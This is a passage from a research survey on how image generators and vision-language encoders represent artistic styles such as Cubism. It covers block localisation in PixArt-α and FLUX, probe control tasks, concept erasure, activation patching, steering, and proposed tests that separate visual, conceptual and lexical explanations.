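The ranking achieved about 85% of the effect and was roughly 28 times faster. However, the search tried only sets of six adjacent blocks, counting the last block as adjacent to the first, which covered 28 of the 376,740 possible sets. It still found a better set than the ranking did, so the blocks where a name contributes most are not exactly those where removing it matters most. One reason may be that the contribution measures a vector's length and ignores its direction. Another is that T5 spreads information about the artist to tokens outside the name, which the formula leaves out.

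The researchers also used the ranking to stop PixArt-α from imitating particular artists. They changed only five blocks, training the model to respond to an artist's name as it would to "a painting". For the 30 artists that PixArt-α imitated best, this removed the style about as well as training the whole network, did less damage to related styles, and was 15% to 20% faster. Like LocoEdit, this result shows that changing a few blocks is enough to break the link between a name and a style, but it leaves open whether the network could still produce the style if prompted another way.

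### Content before colour in FLUX

*SplitFlux* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ranges of blocks in FLUX. They generated pictures from one prompt while feeding a second prompt into some of the blocks, and measured how often the second prompt's object or colour appeared. Each test used ten pairs of prompts and ten random seeds.

| Blocks that received the second prompt | Its object appeared | Its colour appeared |
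|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | 0% | 0% |
| 20–29 | 100% | 0% |
| 30–57 | 0% | 95% |
| 20–57 | 100% | 100% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the early blocks of the second part of FLUX control content and the later ones control style. The blocks separate objects from colours clearly, but the "style" prompts differed only in colour, as in the test behind B-LoRA, so the result does not show that blocks 30 to 57 would turn a portrait into a Cubist one.

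The zeros for blocks 1 to 19 are also ambiguous, because blocks 20 to 57 still received the original prompt in that test and could have overridden what the earlier blocks did.

When Yang and colleagues trained LoRA additions on single pictures, the boundary between content and style was less sharp. Using only the content blocks often lost the subject's identity or structure. Adding blocks 30 to 32 preserved more of the subject but also brought in more of the picture's style. Some features of form evidently belong to both content and style. For example, the shape of a face in a Picasso portrait identifies the sitter and also helps make the picture Cubist.

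### Why some artists need more blocks than others

Zarei and colleagues looked for a pattern in the number of PixArt-α blocks that each artist's style required. Styles that required few blocks included those of Patrick Caulfield, who painted flat areas of colour with black outlines, and James Turrell, who works with light. The densely brushed styles of Monet and Van Gogh required many. The researchers grouped artists by the number of blocks and used GPT-4o to assess whether the groups matched known characteristics of the artists' styles. Its output linked abstract and simple styles to fewer blocks, and detailed and textured ones to more.

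The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers gave GPT-4o lists of artists they had already grouped, and a language model can usually find something the members of a group have in common. Art historians could instead rate each artist's work for abstraction and texture without knowing the number of blocks, and the researchers could then correlate the ratings with that number.

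Fame could explain part of the pattern, since Monet and Van Gogh are much better known than Caulfield and probably appear far more often in the training captions. It cannot explain all of it, because Picasso is as famous as either and needed fewer blocks than Van Gogh. The style measure, CSD, could also contribute if it is especially sensitive to texture, because it may then still detect traces of Van Gogh's brushwork after the rest of his style has gone.

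If the pattern holds, it fits the texture explanation for artists such as Van Gogh, since the model would use the prompt at many depths to produce his brushwork. It is less informative about movements, because every style in the data is an individual artist's. Prompts that name Picasso do not distinguish between his Blue Period, Cubism and his later work. Zarei and colleagues' method would work equally well with prompts such as "a guitar in the Cubist style". Comparing the blocks for "Cubist" with those for Picasso, Braque and Juan Gris would show whether the movement's name affects the picture at the same blocks as the painters' names.

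## Which experiments can tell visual, conceptual and lexical explanations apart?

Finding that "Cubist" and "Picasso" affect a picture at the same blocks would not show whether those blocks represent a look, a concept or a word. To separate these, we need experiments for which the three explanations predict different results:

| Test | Texture explanation | Category explanation | Lexical explanation | Tried on styles? |
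|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare a layer with colour and texture statistics | The layer does little better | The layer does much better | No clear prediction | Not layer by layer |
| Classify works by unfamiliar painters | Works if the painters share a look | Works for every movement | Fails unless the picture contains writing | Yes, on final outputs |
| Describe a movement without naming it | Works for descriptions of surface | Works for form and ideas too | Fails | Mainly on objects |
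| Misspell the name | No clear prediction | Later layers treat it like the correct name | The response depends on the spelling | One artist's name |
| Teach an invented word from examples | New pictures share the examples' surface | New pictures also share their way of building forms | Fails | Yes, for small sets of pictures |
| Write the wrong style name on a painting | No change | No change | The answer follows the written name | Apparently only on objects and textures |
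| Use an encoder trained without text | Works if the painters share a look | Can work | Fails | Yes, on final outputs |
| Remove the movement's direction | Matching by colour and brushwork suffers too | Grouping by movement suffers, even without names | Only naming suffers | In part, in one language model |
| Swap activations between paintings that differ only in style | A different surface is enough to change the answer | A different surface is not enough | Only layers that carry the name have an effect | Apparently not |
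| Steer towards a movement | Colour and brushwork change | The way forms are built changes too | The name in the answer changes | In part, in generators |

These predictions assume that a layer fits one explanation completely. A layer that represents both brushwork and a general concept would give intermediate results.

### Random labels for probes

A probe may succeed by memorising something other than the property it is supposed to detect. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a check for this. They trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. They then created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Grammar is no help in predicting these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label.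 Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo, because the probe could learn almost any labelling of the words. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

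Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, so a probe there can rely more on word identity.

For paintings, the equivalent of a word is an artist. Suppose a researcher has works by 40 painters, ten from each of four movements, so that guessing is 25% accurate. In the control task, each painter gets a random movement. All of Monet's paintings might count as Cubist and all of Picasso's as Baroque. The researcher also trains the probe on the real movements of 32 painters and tests it on the other eight, repeating this until every painter has been in the test set. With invented numbers, the results might be:

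| Invented results | Layer 6 | Layer 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Real movements, familiar painters | 84% | 82% |
| Random movements, familiar painters | 70% | 45% |
| Selectivity | 14 points | 37 points |
| Real movements, unfamiliar painters | 52% | 74% |

Layer 18 provides better evidence than layer 6 of something that painters in a movement share. The probe loses only 8 points on unfamiliar painters at layer 18, compared with 32 at layer 6. The first row shows that movement is slightly easier to read from layer 6, but the probe there can distinguish painters well enough to learn most of the random labels.

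Selectivity can also be low when accuracy on unfamiliar painters is high. If both the painter and the movement were perfectly readable from a layer, the probe would score 100% on real and random labels alike, so its selectivity would be zero, but it could still classify unfamiliar painters perfectly. Something similar happens with real paintings. Ashton found that Pollock, Rothko and Newman are each easy to recognise, but that CLIP's outputs still placed all their works in Abstract Expressionism when the same painter's other paintings were excluded. Across all 32 painters, recognisability had almost no correlation (0.06) with how well the method classified a painter's movement under this exclusion.

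Ashton's results also show why such a test needs many painters. Excluding each painter's other works lowered overall accuracy from 87% to 77%. Among the eight Surrealists, accuracy was 10% for Miró, 20% for Masson, and between 50% and 80% for the other six. With eight painters per movement, one painter can change the movement's accuracy by up to 12.5 points.

A probe can also be highly selective for art movements without detecting anything about form. Impressionists often painted landscapes and Cubists often painted instruments, so a probe that recognised haystacks and guitars would do well on the real labels. Recognising those objects would help much less with random labels, so the probe would be selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the property, but that doesn't follow for art movements.

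Researchers have criticised control tasks on other grounds. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike real language, because the best model for a control task only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels is due to the probe alone, since the activations may contain the information it needs. The second objection clearly applies to paintings, where many painters can be identified from the activations.

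*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly one can encode the labels given the activations. A simple rule that covers all Cubists gives a shorter code than a separate rule for each painter. But a simple rule about guitars would also give a short code, so this method does not remove the problem of subject matter.

Painters who changed style allow another control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which studies a language model's reasoning, assigns a random label to each position in the reasoning, much as one could assign one to each painter. It also shuffles the real labels among the examples at each position. The equivalent for Picasso would be to shuffle the style labels among his own works. A probe trained on the real labels can outperform one trained on the shuffled labels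 only by distinguishing his Cubist paintings from his others, which requires more than recognising Picasso.

### Baselines and balanced subjects

An untrained network is a useful baseline because its activations already contain a lot of information about the input. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on an untrained network that received ELMo's basic word vectors, close to its score on the trained layers. An image encoder with random weights also preserves some information about colour and layout. If a probe identifies artistic movements with 40% accuracy from such an encoder and 45% from the trained one, training has added only five points.

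A colour-only baseline would classify paintings by how much of the canvas each colour covers, and might recognise many Analytical Cubist paintings by their browns and greys. A stronger baseline would add Gram matrices, which also capture brushwork. If a layer's activations do no better than these statistics on unfamiliar painters, the texture explanation is sufficient. If they do better, the extra information could be a general concept, but it could also be composition or subject matter.

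Ashton's test did not control for subject matter. A researcher could do so by using equal numbers of portraits, landscapes and still lifes from each movement. A stricter test would train the probe on portraits and landscapes, then test it on still lifes by painters it was not trained on. The University of Toronto's stylised photographs balance subjects perfectly, but their style labels describe only texture.

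Balancing subject matter works better for some movements than for others. Many Abstract Expressionist paintings depict no recognisable subject, so they can't be matched by subject. In Surrealism, incongruous subjects are part of the style, so a set without them would test only the rest of the style. A drop in accuracy on balanced pictures would therefore mean less for Surrealism than for Cubism.

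### Separating the look from the name

The most direct way to test whether a model depends on a style's name is to describe the style without naming it. Instead of "a Cubist painting", the prompt could be "a picture of objects broken into flat, overlapping planes and seen from several sides at once". The description must also leave out artists' names.

Researchers have tested CLIP on objects described without their names, and it did badly. In *Investigating the Role of Attribute Context in Vision-Language Models for Object Recognition* (2023), removing class names from descriptions lowered accuracy by up to 40.5 points, while changing the adjectives lowered it by at most about 4. *Real Classification by Description* (2024) also found a significant drop on six datasets of similar-looking categories.

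These results favour the lexical explanation for how CLIP matches text with pictures, but they provide little evidence about its image encoder, which never receives the text. Tests of style would be better if they included descriptions with the wrong name, such as "a Baroque painting of objects broken into flat planes". If CLIP still matched this text with Baroque paintings, the name would have outweighed the description.

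Misspellings test the text encoder more directly. *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* (2023) alters prompts with typos, look-alike characters and sound-alike spellings. Applied to "Cubism", these changes could give "Cubsim", "Cub1sm" and "Kubism". The comparison should also include "cubicle", which resembles "Cubism" in spelling but not in meaning. If a layer represents the movement, its activations for "Cubism" should be closer to those for "Kubism" than to those for "cubicle".

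The closest published case for a style is the edit that removed Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion, which also worked when the prompt misspelled his name as "van gog". *Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* (2023) tests generators on prompts with typos and on prompts that name an art style, but in separate scenarios. Combining the two would show whether misspelling a style's name weakens the style. Recording the text encoder's activations would show at which layer those for the correct and incorrect spellings converge, if they do.

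Invented words avoid familiar spellings. Textual inversion has shown that a generator can produce a style without an existing name for it. DreamBooth, a related method, also connects an invented word with a few pictures, but it changes the generator's weights. Zarei and colleagues used it to teach PixArt-α particular subjects, such as an individual dog, by training only nine of its 28 blocks. Because DreamBooth can add something new to the generator, textual inversion is the better test of what the generator already represents.

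A test for a movement should use example pictures by several painters. A researcher could teach the generator one invented word from Cubist portraits by Gris, Metzinger and Gleizes, and another from equally varied portraits in mixed styles. If the generator already has a concept of Cubism, the first word should be easier to learn than the second and should produce convincing Cubist landscapes. If it only copies surface features, the landscapes may have the right browns but ordinary perspective.

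Writing names on pictures is one way to test image encoders. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) adds wrong class names to pictures from ten datasets, including one of textures, and varies the font, size, colour and position of the words. The same design would suit paintings. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models in which written words lowered accuracy by 26% on average.

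Someone could write "Baroque" across a Cubist painting in the same way. Because any writing covers part of the picture, the comparison should include a nonsense word of the same length. If only "Baroque" changes the answer, the encoder has read the name, but it may not normally recognise Cubism by reading. A better test of normal recognition would be to suppress the attention heads that Hufe and colleagues found to be responsible for reading, then check whether the encoder still recognises movements in unaltered paintings.

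An encoder trained without text can't have learned the names. Besides DINOv2, Ashton tested a convolutional network trained only on photographs labelled by object. It correctly placed 76% of Cubist, 81% of Impressionist and 50% of Surrealist paintings when other works by the same painter were excluded. The lower score for Surrealism fits the texture explanation better than the category explanation.

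Comparisons between DINOv2 and CLIP are harder to interpret because the two networks learned from different pictures. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed this difference by training a CLIP and a DINO encoder with the same architecture on the same 10 million pictures. Only CLIP received the captions. The two were almost equally good at recognising everyday objects (65.8% for CLIP, 66.4% for DINO). CLIP was much better at identifying car models (74.7% against 54.1%) but slightly worse at identifying flowers.

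The researchers also looked for pairs of pictures that one encoder rated as very similar and the other did not. The pairs that CLIP rated as similar tended to share a type of object or written text, while DINO's tended to share colours and visual style. This is further evidence against *StyleDecoupler*'s assumption that encoders trained without text represent mainly content. It also suggests that training on captions can make the look of a picture less prominent in an encoder's representation, though "style" here does not mean an art movement.

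The CLIP feature for accidents in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* suggests that captions may still help an encoder group pictures that look different. Captions might help an encoder group Surrealist pictures too. Running Ashton's test on the two encoders trained by Liu, Zhang and colleagues would show whether they do. A third encoder, trained on captions with the style names deleted, would separate the effect of the names from that of the descriptions.

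### Removing, swapping and adding a style

None of the tests so far shows that a network uses what a probe can read. To test this in a language model, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) removed a property from the model's activations and measured how its predictions changed. How well a probe could read a property was not correlated with how much the model depended on it.

In its simplest form, the method takes the direction w that a probe uses, scaled to length one, and removes it from the activations h:

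h′ = h − (w · h) w

Suppose h = (2, 1, 3) and the direction for Cubism is w = (0, 0.6, 0.8). Then w · h = 3, and subtracting 3w from h gives h′ = (2, −0.8, 0.6). This vector has no component along w, so the probe can no longer use it to detect Cubism. A second probe might find another direction, so the researcher repeats the procedure until no linear probe does better than chance. This is a form of concept erasure.

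Testing which tasks a model fails after the directions are removed helps to separate the explanations. Suppose a vision-language model has to choose which two of three paintings belong to the same movement. If it can still do this but can no longer name Cubism, the removed directions probably carried the name. If it also fails to match pictures by colour and brushwork, they carried texture. The conceptual explanation predicts that the model will fail to group the paintings by movement but will still match them by colour and brushwork.

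Experiments that remove a style's direction also need to remove random directions, and directions for colour and subject, for comparison. If most of the Impressionist training pictures are landscapes, the direction for Impressionism may also be a direction for landscapes. Limpijankit and colleagues removed concepts from Qwen3's language model, but the model still had to choose a style's name, so their test could not separate a concept from a word.

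Swapping activations between two paintings, often called patching, requires pairs that differ in style but not in subject. AdaIN can produce pairs that differ only in surface. A researcher who wants the forms to differ too could pair Velázquez's *Las Meninas* with the dozens of versions that Picasso painted in 1957, which draw on Cubism. If a layer represents only texture, swapping its activations within an AdaIN pair should change the model's answer. If it represents how Cubists build forms, only swaps between the Velázquez and a Picasso should change it.

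The *Las Meninas* pair is not perfectly matched, since Picasso also changed details of the scene. Swapping only the component of the activations that a probe links to Cubism would help, as would repeating the test with unrelated subjects. Salazar and colleagues patched activations between pictures of different objects, but apparently no one has published an equivalent experiment for artistic movements.

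Steering adds a direction instead of removing or replacing one. The simplest version subtracts the average activations for other paintings from the average for Cubist paintings, and adds a multiple α of the difference v:

h′ = h + αv

Steering an image generator towards Cubism would have a visible result: a portrait might acquire brown paint and short strokes, or the planes of the face might separate. Steering towards Surrealism would be more informative, because changing only the surface of a picture would hardly be enough to make it Surrealist. Sparse autoencoder features can change lighting and style in SDXL Turbo, which shows that steering can alter a picture's look, but not that it can reproduce an artistic movement.

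Successful steering is weak evidence about where a model represents something. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make a language model more truthful by changing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With a simple steering method, heads selected by probes worked much better than random ones. But once they optimised the change for each set of heads, random heads often worked just as well, and both sets did about as well as adjusting heads throughout the model. Five of 24 randomly chosen heads were as effective on their own, although probes had not done well on any of them.

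A comparison with random locations can lead to the wrong conclusion if the intervention suits some locations better than others. If adding a Cubist direction works at layer 18 but not at layer 6, the researcher should also look for the best change at layer 6.

### Why the best place to edit may be somewhere else

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found a similar problem with causal tracing. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers, could complete correctly. For each fact, they measured how far restoring the activations around a given layer brought back the right answer after noise had corrupted the subject:

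tracing effect = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_original − p_corrupted)

If the probability of the right answer is 0.9 originally, 0.1 with noise and 0.5 after restoration, the effect is 0.5. The researchers then edited a single layer to make the model give a false answer, for instance that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. They measured success by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability the edit achieved:

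edit success = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Facts with a large tracing effect at a layer were generally no easier to change there, although they should be if tracing finds the best place to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual place for this edit, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

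The edits had an average success above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Hase and colleagues suggest that a change at one layer can override information that the model builds up at others. Many layers could store a fact, even though only some do. The two methods also differ in that tracing tests which activations carry a fact, while editing tests which weights can change the answer.

The researchers tried to bring the two closer by editing the model to give the correct answer despite the same noise that tracing uses. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation. They tested short factual statements in two language models, so their results do not show that tracing is equally uninformative about styles.

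In Stable Diffusion 1.4, tracing and editing both point to the first self-attention layer of the text encoder. But both methods acted at the last token of the artist's name. Information spreads to other tokens early, which could make the two methods agree even if that layer doesn't store the style.

Whether an edit to a generator works depends on the method as well as on where the style is, so a failed edit does not show that the location was wrong either. The edit that Basu and colleagues tried in DeepFloyd changed the response to only one token, and it may have failed for that reason even if LocoGen found the right layers.

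Researchers who study generators could use the design of Hase and colleagues to test whether the blocks that receive the most from an artist's name are also the best ones to edit for that artist. Zarei and colleagues have enough artists (1,108) for this test. Training five random blocks for as long as the five they selected would show whether the selection matters.

Zarei and colleagues also point out that no benchmark with known answers exists. Researchers could build one by training a new style into chosen blocks of a generator while keeping the others fixed, then checking whether a localisation method finds the chosen blocks. This would test the method under favourable conditions, since ordinary training may spread a style across more blocks.

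### Establishing that a layer holds a concept of Cubism

No single test in the table is sufficient. For a layer of a vision-language model, good evidence of a concept of Cubism would require all of the following:

1. A linear probe recognises Cubism in works by unfamiliar painters and in kinds of subject that were absent from its training. It clearly outperforms colour and Gram statistics, and the same probe on an untrained network.
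2. The probe still works on paintings without writing, and a wrong style name on the canvas has no more effect than a nonsense word.
3. Removing the probe's directions makes the model worse at grouping Cubist paintings when it doesn't have to name them. Removing random, colour or subject directions does much less harm.
4. Transferring only those directions from a Cubist painting makes the model treat a painting in another style as Cubist, whatever the two paintings depict. Transferring them from a photograph with a merely Cubist surface does not.

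The first two conditions establish that the layer represents something more general than a painter, a palette or a word, and the other two establish that the model uses it. To claim that this specific layer holds the concept, a researcher would also have to run the tests at other layers, with interventions optimised for each. If several layers pass, either the concept is distributed across them or the later layers are carrying forward what an earlier one computed.

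If a generator's text encoder represents Cubism as a concept, the word "Cubism", a misspelling of it and a description that doesn't name it should produce similar activations along the same directions, while "cubicle" should not. Adding those directions to the encoding of a neutral prompt should produce Cubist portraits, landscapes and still lifes that art historians can distinguish from pictures with only Cubist colours and brushwork.

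A movement such as Surrealism might fail the first condition even in a network that represents it well, because its painters' works have little in common visually. The probe's failure would be evidence that the concept is missing only if the training examples covered more of the movement's variety, including both Miró's abstract signs and Magritte's realistic scenes.
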